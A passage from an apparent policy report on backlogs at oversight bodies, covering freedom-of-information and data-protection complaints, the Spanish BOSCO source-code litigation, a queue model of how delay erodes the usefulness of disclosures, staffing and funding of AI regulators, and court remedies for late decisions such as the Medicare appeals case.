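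The cuts probably contributed to the backlog, but the figures are not enough to determine how much, because demand rose in the same year. Unless the agencies had spare capacity, record intake would have increased the backlog even if no one had left. The government-wide backlog had also already grown by about a third in fiscal 2024, before the cuts.

The sizes of the two changes are also hard to compare. Suppose an agency starts the year with a backlog of 15,000 requests and receives 100,000 more. If it processes 4% fewer requests than it receives, and the unanswered ones all become overdue, its backlog grows by 27%. So a large rise in the backlog doesn't imply a large fall in output. The government as a whole processed a record number of requests, which suggests that its output did not fall, although output may have fallen at the 25 agencies.

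Agencies can process more requests with fewer full-time staff by using contractors or people who spend part of their time on requests, since neither group is counted as full-time staff. They can also buy better software or close more requests quickly on procedural grounds. A rise in simple requests, such as requests for one's own immigration file, would have the same effect. Some of these changes would be improvements, while others would only move the work to other people or leave requesters with less.

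The figures show that the 25 agencies did not have enough spare capacity to lose those staff and keep up with demand. Comparing the agencies with one another would better test whether the cuts caused the backlogs to grow. The case that they did would be much stronger if the agencies that lost the most staff also had the fastest-growing backlogs, after allowing for differences in intake and type of request.

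Saving on request staff affects the reviewers later. A late reply lets the requester go to court without waiting any longer, so the agency may spend some of the savings on lawyers.

### Losing a quorum

A body can have plenty of staff and money and still be unable to make decisions. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees against dismissal and other serious penalties. It has three members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and needs two for a quorum, the minimum number that can lawfully act.

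In early 2025 one member retired and President Trump dismissed another, Cathy Harris. Courts twice returned her to office, but in April the Supreme Court allowed her removal to take effect while the case continued. That left the Board with one member, and it had no quorum until October. Meanwhile, the government was dismissing large numbers of employees, and many of them were appealing.

The Board's administrative judges, who are permanent staff, continued to make the first decision in each case. But either side can ask the members to review a judge's decision, and those requests had to wait. An employee who lost could let the decision become final and go to a federal court instead. If the agency lost and asked for a review, the employee could not avoid the wait. The law usually gives such employees their job or pay back in the meantime, but the dispute stays open.

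The Board had built up a larger backlog before, when it had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. Almost 3,800 cases were waiting by the end, and the new members took most of the next three years to work through them. Hiring more judges during the gap would have made that queue longer, because more first decisions would have led to more requests for review.

An Indian commissioner can decide alone, so a commission there stops only when every seat is empty, whereas the Board stops when two of its three seats are empty. Requiring several members to agree protects the parties from one person's mistakes or bias, but it makes a body easier to paralyse, by neglect or on purpose. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by letting members stay until a successor arrives, by staggering their terms, or by making the first-level decision final if the members don't review it within a set time.

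Among the AI bodies, the EU's scientific panel is the most exposed to a similar problem, because its alerts need a majority of all members. If 40 of the 60 experts took part in a vote, 31 would have to agree. The experts have other jobs, so turnout could be low enough to block an alert that most voters supported.

### Hiring people who understand AI

The European Commission's AI Office, which had 145 staff in July 2026, has found it hard to recruit technical specialists. It competes for them with the companies it supervises, which can pay several times as much. EU institutions pay on fixed scales and normally hire only citizens of member states, which excludes many experienced researchers in the United States and Britain. Selection is also slow, so a good candidate may take another job before it ends.

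The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more technical staff than the Office's safety unit. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far above normal civil-service pay, and has recruited senior people from leading AI companies. A government can evidently hire such experts if it is willing to pay more than its usual rules allow.

The comparison is less useful for judging casework. The institute does not enforce a law or hear complaints, and it largely depends on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. Its researchers can choose which models to study and when to stop. Enforcement staff have to answer companies' objections and write decisions that can withstand a court challenge, which requires lawyers and investigators as well as engineers.

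To reach Pour Demain's estimate of at least 160 people by 2030, the Office would have to add about 125 to the roughly 35 enforcement staff it had in mid-2026, or about 36 a year for three and a half years. The 38 new posts that the Commission has proposed for 2027 would cover roughly one year of that. If 15% of the staff left each year, the Office would need to hire about 50 people a year.

National authorities face the same shortage, and 27 countries are looking for the same few specialists. The AI Act lets member states call on the scientific panel's experts, possibly for a fee, which could suit small states that see only a few difficult cases a year. For ordinary complaints, such as one about a hiring tool, authorities will mostly need caseworkers who can establish facts and apply the law. Caseworkers are easier to find, and data-protection authorities have experience training them.

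### Budget votes, fees and levies

Most oversight bodies get their money from a vote on the public budget, so nobody has to pay to complain and the body does not depend on the companies it supervises. However, the amount does not change with the number of incoming cases, and a budget that takes a year to agree is always based on old figures. Freedom-of-information bodies also face a conflict of interest because they investigate the government that decides their funding.

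Charging a fee for each case makes a body's income rise and fall with its workload, which allowed the Digital Services Act's dispute bodies to expand so quickly. It also gives a body reason to attract cases and close them quickly, and less reason to prevent them. After a quiet year, a body may have to let trained staff go and replace them later.

Under a levy, every supervised organisation pays a regular charge, whether or not anyone has complained about it. The UK regulator funds its data-protection work this way, charging organisations that use personal data between £52 and £3,763 a year, depending on their size. Its freedom-of-information work depends on a government grant, which did not increase automatically when freedom-of-information complaints rose by 45% in 2025/26. Levy income doesn't rise with complaints either, but it grows with the number of organisations and does not compete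 with hospitals and schools for money.

The EU already charges very large online platforms a supervision levy under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting the charges for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court let the charges stand temporarily so the Commission could correct the mistake.

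A similar levy on the developers of general-purpose AI models could give the AI Office a steadier income than the annual EU budget, on which its proposed posts depend. The companies could easily afford it, and the charge could rise with the size of the market. But few companies make the most capable models, so each would pay a noticeable share of its supervisor's costs. Legislators would need to fix the rate in law so that a company could not threaten the Office's income during an investigation. They could also attach conditions to the money, as the US Congress does with the fees drug companies pay for reviews of new medicines.

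More money would help the AI Office only if it could pay enough to attract specialists. In India, where the law limits each information commission to 11 commissioners and politicians choose when to appoint them, extra funds would be most useful for support staff. The central commission could test this cheaply by giving a few commissioners larger teams for six months and comparing the number and quality of their decisions with those of the other commissioners.

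## What waiting does to a disclosure or a complaint

At some Indian commissions the estimated wait for a ruling is close to 20 years, and by then even a correct ruling may be useless to the person who asked for it. A review is stale if its decision arrives after the information or remedy has lost most of its use. Some disclosures go stale on a known date, such as a traffic study that a resident needs in order to respond to a public consultation before it closes. A ruling can also go stale when someone replaces the system in dispute. If an employer has already switched to another hiring tool, a ruling that the old one broke the law does little for future applicants, although people the old tool rejected may still be able to claim compensation.

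Evidence can also disappear while a complaint waits. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. In early 2026, some complaints to the UK regulator waited more than nine months for a caseworker. An AI authority with a similar queue could open a complaint and find that the organisation had lawfully deleted the logs. If it has the power, the authority could prevent this with little effort by telling the organisation, on the day the complaint arrives, to preserve the evidence.

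Complainants also drop out because they move house, run out of money or find the information elsewhere, and the body closes the file without deciding who was right.

### A model of lost usefulness

Suppose a piece of information loses the same proportion of its usefulness every month, so that after a wait of t months a share e^(−δt) is left, where δ is the decay rate. If usefulness halves every six months, δ is ln(2)/6, or about 0.116 a month, and a quarter is left after a year.

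Real waits vary from case to case. In the single-server queue, the time a case stays open follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/(μ − λ), where μ is capacity and λ is intake. Averaging e^(−δt) over that distribution gives:

share kept = (μ − λ)/(μ − λ + δ)

The table applies both versions to a six-month half-life. The last column covers information that becomes useless on a fixed date three months after the appeal, such as the end of a consultation.

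| Average wait | Share kept if waits vary | Share kept if everyone waits equally long | Decided within three months if waits vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 71% | 63% |
| 6 months | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| 12 months | 42% | 25% | 22% |
| 24 months | 27% | 6% | 12% |

Varying waits preserve more usefulness than a uniform wait with the same average, because the early cases gain more than the late ones lose. With an average wait of 12 months, 39% of cases take less than six months, and they account for about 70% of the usefulness that survives.

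The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that the body takes them in order, and that its queue has settled into a steady state. It also assumes that all information loses its use at the same rate and that every applicant stays to the end and wins. When waits are long, the steady state is the hardest of these assumptions to believe. An average wait of 12 months implies that the body can close just one more case a year than it receives, and ordinary fluctuations would be much larger than that. A body with year-long waits is more likely to be overloaded or working through old cases. If it takes those in order, the column for equal waits is the better guide. At the Australian regulator's clearance time of 14.5 months, information with a six-month half-life would keep 19% of its use.

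The half-life matters as much as the wait. With a half-life of five years instead of six months, a 12-month wait would preserve 87%. A single dispute can involve information with both short and long half-lives, as happened in Spain.

### Seven years for the BOSCO source code

Electricity retailers in Spain use BOSCO, a program that belongs to the ministry for the ecological transition, to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. In 2018 Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid that campaigns for transparency, launched a website to help people apply. Some rejected applicants got in touch, and Civio found that BOSCO was handling some claims wrongly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*. A widowed pensioner with an income above the limit could still qualify because of her status, but BOSCO automatically rejected her if she applied under the means test.

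On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other document that explained how it worked. The dates below come from *Sentencia 1119/2025*, the Spanish Supreme Court judgment that ended the case.

| Date | Stage | Months since previous stage | Result for Civio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2018 | Request to the ministry | – | No reply, which the law treats as a refusal |
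| 27 November 2018 | Complaint to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance | 2 | – |
| 18 February 2019 | Council's decision | 3 | Won everything except the source code |
| 30 December 2021 | Central administrative court | 34 | Lost |
| 30 April 2024 | National High Court | 28 | Lost |
| 11 September 2025 | Supreme Court | 16 | Won the right to the source code |

The Supreme Court ruled six days short of seven years after the request. The Council, the oversight body in this case, needed less than three months and the courts took the other six and a half years, so extra staff at the Council would have saved almost no time.

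The ministry used part of that time to strengthen its argument. The Council had rejected its claim that releasing the information would endanger national and public security, because the ministry had barely explained why. In court, the ministry submitted a technical report from December 2019, which warned that attackers could study the code, find unknown weaknesses and reach applicants' tax and social security records. It also submitted an assessment in which the National Cryptologic Centre concluded that publishing source code makes any program's weaknesses more severe. Civio objected that the ministry was adding new grounds, but the National High Court ruled that it was entitled to do so.

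The Council's partial decision was very useful because it got Civio a functional analysis, which sets out what BOSCO does and how, and a list of test cases with the program's expected response to each type of applicant. That year, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed errors that had kept eligible people from receiving the discount. In its Supreme Court appeal, Civio named two of them: BOSCO turned down widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

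The central administrative court drew the opposite conclusion from the same documents. It saw no need for the code because the documents explained how the program worked, and it said anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge it individually. But Civio wanted to check whether the program actually followed its specification, which the documents couldn't show. Refused applicants would also have found it hard to bring a challenge, because BOSCO's refusals came without reasons.

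The Supreme Court sided with Civio. According to Civio (2025), the court considered it important that BOSCO decides automatically and that a single mistake can deny the discount to thousands of people. It found that the government had not shown how release would cause concrete harm, and that the lower courts had accepted the security claims without testing them or weighing them against the public interest.

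By then the program had changed from the version Civio had asked about. Ten laws had changed the rules of the discount since the request, according to Rodríguez's *El bono social en energía* (2026). In late 2022 the ministry launched a check for a new, temporary category of vulnerable consumer, under the *Resolución de 24 de noviembre de 2022* (BOE, 2022), a notice in Spain's official gazette. Since August 2024 the program has also checked automatically, in most of the country, whether an applicant receives the national minimum income, as the *Resolución de 26 de julio de 2024* (BOE, 2024) ordered. Civio had requested the version in use in 2018, which someone BOSCO refused in 2019 would need to prove a mistake. People applying now need the current version.

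More people had a stake in the answer as the discount's coverage grew from 1.15 million households in April 2021 to 1.73 million in December 2025. MITECO's *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia Nacional contra la Pobreza Energética* (2026), a ministry press release, reports that coverage has grown 60% since 2018. The discount was 25% for vulnerable households and 40% for severely vulnerable ones under the 2017 rules, rose to 65% and 80% in October 2022, and had fallen to 42.75% and 57.5% by the time of the ruling. A wrongful refusal therefore cost a household most while the case was waiting at the National High Court.

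After winning, Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025. The group has counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, 324 of them at central government level.

The precedent, however, has kept its value. Anyone who asks a Spanish authority for the code of a program that decides on benefits can now cite it. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio was preparing requests in August 2026 about algorithms in social security and the public employment services, with a grant to pick two or three cases for litigation. The ruling came too late to be much help to the households that BOSCO wrongly refused in 2019, but it may greatly help people whom other programs refuse in 2027.

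### Disclosures that outlive a model

BOSCO was still in use after seven years, which few AI models will be. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, about one model every 12 days, Google would release some 17 models in the seven months the Australian regulator takes on average to close a review. Seven weeks is a short period and the pace may not last, but even a company that released one model a quarter would release four or five in the regulator's clearance time of 14.5 months.

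Companies that have built products on a model may keep using it for a year or more after a newer one is released. How long a disclosure stays useful depends on what it describes.

| Disclosure | Use after the model's replacement |
|---|---|
| Training data | High: developers reuse data in later models, and an author whose work they copied may still have a claim |
| Incident records | High: injured people still need them, and later systems can fail in the same way |
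| Safety policies | High until the developer rewrites them, since they apply to each new model |
| Test results for one model | Low: they mattered most to people deciding whether to release or use it, though they remain a baseline for comparison |
| Technical documentation for companies building on the model | None once the provider withdraws the model |

People can allow for delays when they write a request. An explanation of how a developer decides whether any model is safe enough to release will probably still be useful a year later, but one model's score on one test may not be. In either case, the developer may no longer have to keep the records by the time a request is resolved. A dispute as long as Civio's would outlast the five years for which California's SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted safety documents.

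Reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, for example, will do the company little harm if its rivals make the same advances within a year. A reviewer could uphold a redaction for, say, 12 months and order release after that. The developer would keep its lead, and nobody would have to file a second request. But readers who need the evidence to judge a model in use now would still get it late.

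### Who gains from delay

A body that refuses to release information keeps it secret for as long as the dispute lasts, even if it loses. If the information loses half its usefulness every six months, a one-year wait destroys three-quarters of it, even when a reviewer is certain to overturn the refusal. The main cost of fighting is legal fees, which the officials who make that decision in a public body don't pay themselves.

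Waiting also reduces the number of opponents. If, to take an invented figure, 5% of the remaining applicants gave up each month, fewer than half would be left after 14.5 months. Giving up acts as extra decay in the formula, so δ rises from 0.116 to about 0.167 and the share kept at an average wait of 12 months falls from 42% to 33%, ignoring the small benefit to everyone else when somebody leaves the queue. Those who leave first are unlikely to be a random selection. Civio had an experienced lawyer and several other court cases running, and it could treat the dispute as part of its work. It lost twice before it won, and both courts ordered it to pay costs. A household refused a discount on its electricity bill would rarely take that risk.

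Showing that anyone delays on purpose is much harder. An opinion piece in The Point, an Australian outlet, describes depriving regulators of resources as part of a deliberate strategy. It reports that the Australian regulator had 807 reviews more than a year old in 2025, ten times as many as in 2018. Those numbers show neglect, but they would be the same if the government simply had other priorities. Civio, which has more reason than most to suspect bad faith, writes that the cause is sometimes "mere administrative routine". Better evidence would be a pattern in which authorities fight disclosure for years and then release the documents shortly before a hearing, mainly in cases that embarrass them.

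Delay can also hurt the refusing side. A company that has done nothing wrong stays under suspicion until someone clears it. If the Council had ordered the release of the BOSCO code in 2019 and the ministry had complied, the decision would have concerned one program. The government instead fought the case to the Supreme Court, and the resulting precedent covers all such programs.

Oversight bodies have a mild incentive of their own. Each withdrawal shortens an overloaded body's queue without any work on the merits.

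### How 500 Australian reviews ended

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner closed 500 freedom-of-information reviews between April and June 2026, and 24 of them ended in a ruling on whether the agency's decision was right. Both figures are from the total row of the regulator's table.

| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant withdrew | 234 | 47% |
| Failure to comply with a direction | 125 | 25% |
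| Outside the office's jurisdiction | 88 | 18% |
| Commissioner set aside or varied the agency's decision | 20 | 4% |
| Referred to a tribunal | 7 | 1% |
| Commissioner affirmed the agency's decision | 4 | 1% |
| Withdrawn after conciliation | 4 | 1% |
| Other, such as lost contact with the applicant | 18 | 4% |

The equivalent table for January to March seems very different, with 161 decisions that the commissioner affirmed and only 17 failures to comply. Taken literally, the table means that a third of the 548 closures that quarter were rulings on the merits, and that agencies won most of them.

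The labels in the earlier table are probably wrong. The later table has a column for applicants who failed to cooperate, and the earlier one doesn't. If someone left out that heading, every label after it would have moved one place. Putting it back turns the 161 into failures to comply and leaves eight affirmed decisions and 13 set aside, which is close to the pattern in the next quarter. The printed labels would also mean that the commissioner affirmed 53 decisions in reviews lodged less than three months earlier, and the office rarely rules that fast. With the labels corrected, 21 of the 548 closures were merits rulings.

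At least 23 of the 24 rulings made between April and June were in reviews from 2022 to 2024. Thirteen were in reviews from 2022, so those applicants had waited more than three years. Most applicants who got a ruling had a good case, since the commissioner changed the agency's decision in 20 of the 24. None of the 383 reviews both lodged and closed in 2026 ended in a ruling. The office's average time to close, which fell to seven months, therefore mostly reflects cases closed without a ruling.

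The 234 withdrawals are the hardest to interpret. Some applicants withdraw because the agency has released the documents, a good result that may well be common, since most recent reviews have been about agencies that missed their deadlines. Of the reviews lodged in 2026, 184 ended in withdrawal within six months, and late replies from agencies would explain many of those. The reviews from 2023 look worse. The office closed 24 of them in the quarter, of which 19 were withdrawn, four ended because the office lost contact with the applicant, and one ended in a ruling. After more than two years, some of the 19 applicants who withdrew may finally have received their documents, but others had probably stopped needing them. The office could ask people why they are withdrawing and publish the answers in one more column.

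### Measured harm from slow disability decisions

To measure how waiting harms people, researchers have to compare similar people who waited for different lengths of time, rather than count withdrawals. A simple comparison of short and long waits misleads, because difficult cases take longer and the people in them may be worse off anyway. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem in its study of US disability insurance, which pays benefits to workers who can no longer do substantial work.

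The Social Security Administration assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners work faster than others, so some applicants wait longer for reasons unrelated to their health or job prospects. Autor and colleagues used a database of the agency's workload to identify these differences in speed and followed the applicants' later employment. They also separated the effect of waiting from the effect of receiving benefits, which itself discourages work.

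Longer waits reduced both employment and earnings in the years after the decision. Scaling up to the whole time that applicants spend in the process, Autor and colleagues estimated that delay lowered later employment by about 3.6 percentage points (7%) for people whose claims failed and about 5.2 points (33%) for people whose claims succeeded. This implies that without the delay about 51 in every 100 unsuccessful applicants would have had jobs, compared with about 16 in every 100 successful ones.

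The likely reason is that applicants have to show they can't work, so most stay out of work while they wait, and their skills and contacts fade. Appeals add to the damage, because people whose first application fails spend an average of more than 15 additional months contesting the refusal, according to Autor and colleagues. The estimates of the total effect are less certain than the basic finding, because they extrapolate from differences between fast and slow examiners to the much longer duration of the full process.

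These percentages don't apply to oversight bodies. Someone waiting for a document or the outcome of a data-protection complaint can usually carry on working, so the harm should be smaller and of a different kind. People challenging an automated refusal of a benefit, as BOSCO's rejected applicants were, are a closer parallel because they go without the money while they wait. Oversight bodies could still use the same method. A body that assigned complaints to caseworkers at random could check whether complainants with slower caseworkers withdrew more often, or were less likely to get a remedy they could still use.

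## Deadlines and remedies for late decisions

What the law provides when an oversight body misses a deadline affects how much harm the delay does and who bears it. Lawmakers can set a deadline with no consequence for missing it, or they can attach one. One consequence is a deemed decision, an outcome the law assumes if the body hasn't ruled by the deadline. Another is a right to go to court. A court may also order the body to clear its whole queue.

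| Rule when the body is late | Who bears the cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline without a consequence | The person waiting | The body misses it freely |
| Deemed refusal | The person who asked, who must take the next step | The queue moves to the next level |
| Deemed approval or release | Whoever the refusal would have protected | Mistakes that nobody can undo |
| Right to go to court | The complainant and the courts | People who can afford to sue overtake the rest |
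| Court order to clear the backlog | The body and its funder | Hurried or superficial closures |

A deemed refusal can help the person refused. Spanish law treated the ministry's silence about the BOSCO program as a refusal, so Civio could complain after two months. Otherwise, the ministry could have blocked the complaint by never answering.

Defaults that favour the applicant put much more pressure on the decision-maker. Under the EU's merger rules, a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline, so the public bears the consequences of a late decision. The Commission can pause the deadline when companies withhold information, which stops them from winning approval by stalling. Similarly, under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority's restriction on a dangerous AI system is treated as justified if neither the Commission nor another authority objects within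 three months. An authority too busy to review the restriction therefore accepts it by default, and the company bears the consequences if it was a mistake.

Interim measures, temporary orders made before the final decision, can reduce the harm of a long wait. An authority might suspend a hiring tool while it investigates, although this burdens the employer before anyone has found a breach. In a dispute over disclosure, temporary release makes no sense because nobody can take the information back. The useful orders there, which take little staff time, are to preserve the evidence, give the reviewer the full text at once and publish the undisputed passages.

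### Complaints that EU authorities cannot turn away

Article 78(2) of the GDPR lets complainants go to court after three months without news. This is mostly a remedy for silence, since the authority can avoid a lawsuit by sending a progress report. The investigation only has to finish within a "reasonable period".

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been stricter about what an authority must eventually do with a complaint. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that authorities must handle complaints "with all due diligence" and that courts can review their decisions in full. It rejected the idea that a complaint is a kind of petition, which an authority could acknowledge and file away.

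In a case from the German state of Hesse, the court considered what an authority must do once it has found a breach. An employee of a savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank reported this to the state's data-protection commissioner in November 2019 but did not tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained in July 2020. The commissioner questioned the bank, which had disciplined the employee and obtained her written assurance that she had neither kept the data nor passed them on. Within six weeks of the complaint, he told the customer that he would take no action against the bank. The customer wanted a fine and sued.

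The ruling came four years later, in September 2024, and the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) reproduces it. Complainants have no right to have a company fined. An authority may exceptionally take no corrective action if the organisation has already fixed the problem and is complying with the law, and if inaction would not undermine strong enforcement. Otherwise it must act when a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. A short-staffed authority can therefore avoid preparing sanctions for problems that are already over, but it must still investigate to establish that they are over.

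Over about 20 months, one man sent Austria's data protection authority 77 complaints against different organisations, an average of nearly four a month, and regularly telephoned with additions. In April 2020 the authority refused to act on one of the complaints, about an unanswered request for his data, citing a GDPR rule that lets authorities charge for or refuse "excessive" requests. According to *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), an account by the privacy campaign group noyb, the authority had capped complaints at two a month per person.

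The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025) confirmed that the exception covers complaints, but held that a large number of complaints is not enough to invoke it, because someone whom 77 organisations have ignored may have 77 valid complaints. The authority has to show abusive intent, for example that the person is trying to paralyse it by complaining about organisations with which he has no real connection. If it does, it may either charge a fee or refuse to act, as long as it gives reasons and the choice is proportionate.

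The court also rejected the argument that someone who files many complaints takes staff away from other complainants. Member states must give authorities enough resources to process every complaint, and must add more as complaints increase. This makes the government that sets the budget legally responsible for a shortage. But the judgment did not provide funding, and a complainant cannot use it to make a parliament hire staff. Until the budget grows, complainants may wait years for a decision they have a right to.

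The Austrian authority lost again in 2026, this time for rejecting a complaint because a court already had the matter. A doctor had asked a rating website to delete his data, then complained to the authority and sued the website at the same time. McCann FitzGerald's *Parallel remedies under the GDPR* reports that the Court of Justice found the rejection unlawful because people may use both routes at once. But national law may let an authority suspend a complaint until the court has ruled. In Delo, Lord Justice Warby had taken almost the opposite view, treating the option of suing as a reason for the UK regulator to stop early.

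Companies have a little more room to refuse than authorities do. In March 2026 the court held that even a person's first request to a company for their own data can be abusive if it is made only to claim compensation afterwards, according to Agence Europe. That may prevent a few complaints. But an understaffed EU authority still can't refuse complaints because they are numerous or ignore them as unimportant, so it copes mainly by delaying decisions.

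### A timetable from April 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2518*, adopted on 26 November 2025, sets the first detailed EU deadlines for GDPR complaints. It covers only cross-border cases, in which the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads and others can object. The rules on investigations apply to complaints lodged after 2 April 2027.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Receiving authority rejects a complaint that lacks required information | 2 weeks |
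| Receiving authority sends the complaint to the lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that the case belongs to it | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead authority submits a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, or 12 in simple cases |
| Extension for a complex case, once only | Up to 12 months |
| Final decision, if no other authority objects | 1 month after the period for objections |

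If each authority took all the time it is allowed, a draft decision would come about 18 months after the complaint, or about 30 months with the extension. Information that loses half its usefulness every six months would have an eighth of its original usefulness after 18 months and about 3% after 30. These limits might prevent the worst delays, but they are far too long for someone who needs a document soon.

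Missing a deadline does not make a decision unlawful, so companies cannot escape a fine on that ground. But a complainant who sues under Article 78(2) can rely on the missed deadline, and the court must take it into account. This is an improvement because an authority can no longer rely so easily on progress reports. If the lead authority also misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need can impose a provisional measure in its own country. By then, the people protected by the measure would have waited two and a half years, although the GDPR's ordinary urgency procedure is available earlier.

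The early-resolution rule will probably save more staff time than any deadline. It covers complaints about individual rights, such as an unanswered request for data. If the authority has evidence that the organisation has since complied, it tells the complainant that it considers the matter closed, and the complaint is resolved unless the complainant objects within four weeks. These complaints do not go through the full investigation procedure, but the authority can still pursue the organisation for repeated breaches. Unanswered requests are among the most common complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands, so the saving could be large.

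This treats silence as agreement, which disadvantages people who miss the message or don't understand it. The required plain language reduces that risk, but authorities should still count how many complaints end because the complainant agreed and how many end because the complainant didn't reply.

Two smaller rules may help with AI-written complaints. Authorities may limit the length of submissions, and a complaint needs at most five pieces of information, which a short form can collect. In return, every complaint must lead to a decision that the complainant can challenge in court, so a letter that merely files the complaint for reference would not be enough.

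### Britain's remedy for silence

In Britain, a letter closing a complaint can count as an outcome. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and the academic Michael Veale complained to the regulator about the auctions that decide which advert a web page shows. The regulator closed their complaint but used it in a wider investigation of the industry. The Upper Tribunal accepted this as an outcome in 2021, and the Court of Appeal later agreed in Delo.

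The same Upper Tribunal judgment showed that the regulator's freedom has limits. A young person known as EW complained that a council had refused several requests for his data. According to Inforrm, the tribunal ordered the regulator, whatever its other priorities, to write to the council within 14 days and finish its investigation within two months. The tribunal gives weight to the regulator's expertise but decides for itself what counts as an appropriate investigation. Limited resources can therefore justify a shallow investigation, as in Delo, but may not justify failing to investigate when the question is simple and the breach looks clear.

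The First-tier Tribunal's *Katherine Bishop v The Information Commissioner* (2026) shows that the usual remedy is weaker than EW's. Bishop had asked an NHS hospital trust for camera footage of herself, and on 5 September 2024 she complained to the regulator that she had not received it. In January 2025 the regulator replied that it would keep a record of her complaint. When she objected, it told her that a caseworker would pick the matter up in about 16 weeks, but none did because of what the regulator later called an administrative oversight.

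Bishop applied to the tribunal on 17 September 2025. The regulator first asked the tribunal to strike out her application, arguing that the January letter was an outcome. It then contacted the trust, and on 26 November it found that the trust had broken the law. By then the trust had sent Bishop some redacted footage. In March 2026 the tribunal ruled that the regulator had breached its three-month duty, but took no action because Bishop now had her outcome.

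The regulator can therefore end any such case by issuing an outcome, however late. But Bishop's complaint had sat for more than a year, and the regulator reached a finding ten weeks after she applied. Her application probably pushed it to act. If so, the right to apply moves people who know about it ahead of those who don't.

The time limit makes this remedy harder to use. According to the First-tier Tribunal's decision in *Eric Matthew W. Masaba v The Information Commissioner* (2026), an application must arrive within 28 days of the end of a six-month period that starts when the regulator receives the complaint. Masaba had complained in May 2020 and applied in February 2026. The judge struck out the case, and the regulator no longer had the file. Few people wait that long, but by autumn 2025 the regulator was taking about 29 weeks to assign a new complaint, according to Inforrm. Someone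 who waited for a caseworker before applying would have had about a week left. The tribunal can accept late applications, as it did for Bishop, who has a disability.

The deadlines the regulator sets for itself have been no firmer. It aimed to answer 80% of data-protection complaints within 90 days, but the share it failed to answer in that time rose from 15.2% in 2023/24 to 70% in 2024/25.

### Lack of staff as a defence

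Australia's courts have gone furthest in accepting limited resources as a reason for delay. Rex Patrick, a former senator, asked the Federal Court to rule that the Information Commissioner had unreasonably delayed a group of his freedom-of-information reviews, some of them more than two years old. In Australian law a delay is unreasonable only if no reasonable person could think it justified. In May 2023, in *Patrick v Australian Information Commissioner*, Justice Michael Wheelahan dismissed the case, largely because the Commissioner had many other reviews and too few people to do them. The Full Court dismissed Patrick's appeal in 2024.

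The judge had good reason to be cautious. If a court orders a body to decide one person's case first and nothing else changes, everyone else waits slightly longer. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on this reasoning in 1991, when it refused to make the Food and Drug Administration speed up a generic drug company's application. But the Australian approach has a perverse result. A government that underfunds its regulator gives it a better excuse for delay, and benefits from that delay when the government's own documents are at issue. The Court of Justice avoids this by holding the state responsible, though that does little for the individual complainant.

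A court can protect everyone in the queue only by making an order that covers the whole queue. American hospitals obtained one.

### The Medicare appeals

Hospitals can appeal when Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, refuses to pay them. At the third level of appeal, an administrative law judge in the Department of Health and Human Services has 90 days to decide. In the 2013 fiscal year the department received almost 400,000 appeals at this level but could process only about 72,000, according to the American Hospital Association's *Appeals court revives lawsuit over ALJ delays*. By July 2014 more than 800,000 were pending, or 11 years of work at that rate. Much of the rise came from government contractors, who audited past payments and were paid a share of what they recovered.

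The association and several hospitals sued in May 2014. They lost at first, but in February 2016 the D.C. Circuit revived the case in *American Hospital Association, et al v. Sylvia Burwell* (2016). The court held that the department had a clear duty to meet the deadline and that the hospitals had a right to demand it. The department pointed out that hospitals could escalate a late appeal, moving it to the next level without a ruling. Justia's *American Hospital Ass'n v. Burwell* (2016) notes that the court found this inadequate, because a hospital that escalated would lose its hearing before a judge and the next level was overloaded too.

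A month later another federal appeals court read the same law the other way. According to Justia's *Cumberland Cnty. Hosp. v. Burwell* (2016), the court held that the law does not guarantee a hearing within 90 days, only a series of steps that a hospital must complete before going to court. Whether a deadline gives anyone an enforceable right can therefore depend on whether the law also lets people escalate a late case. Legislators who add a right to escalate may unintentionally weaken the deadline.

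In the D.C. case the department asked for a pause until September 2017 while it worked on reforms. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2016) refused because the delays had grown since the hospitals sued. That December he ordered the department to clear the backlog by the end of 2020. The appeals court cancelled the order in 2017. According to Midpage, it reasoned that a judge may set targets and leave the means to the department, but cannot order the impossible or the illegal. The department had argued that it could meet the targets only through settlements that Medicare law did not allow, and that strict deadlines would attract more appeals.

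Boasberg set new targets on 1 November 2018, based on the department's forecast of 426,594 pending appeals for that fiscal year (American Hospital Association, 2018). The last column applies his percentages to that figure.

| End of fiscal year | Required reduction | Appeals left |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19% | about 345,500 |
| 2020 | 49% | about 217,600 |
| 2021 | 75% | about 106,600 |
| 2022 | 100% | 0 |

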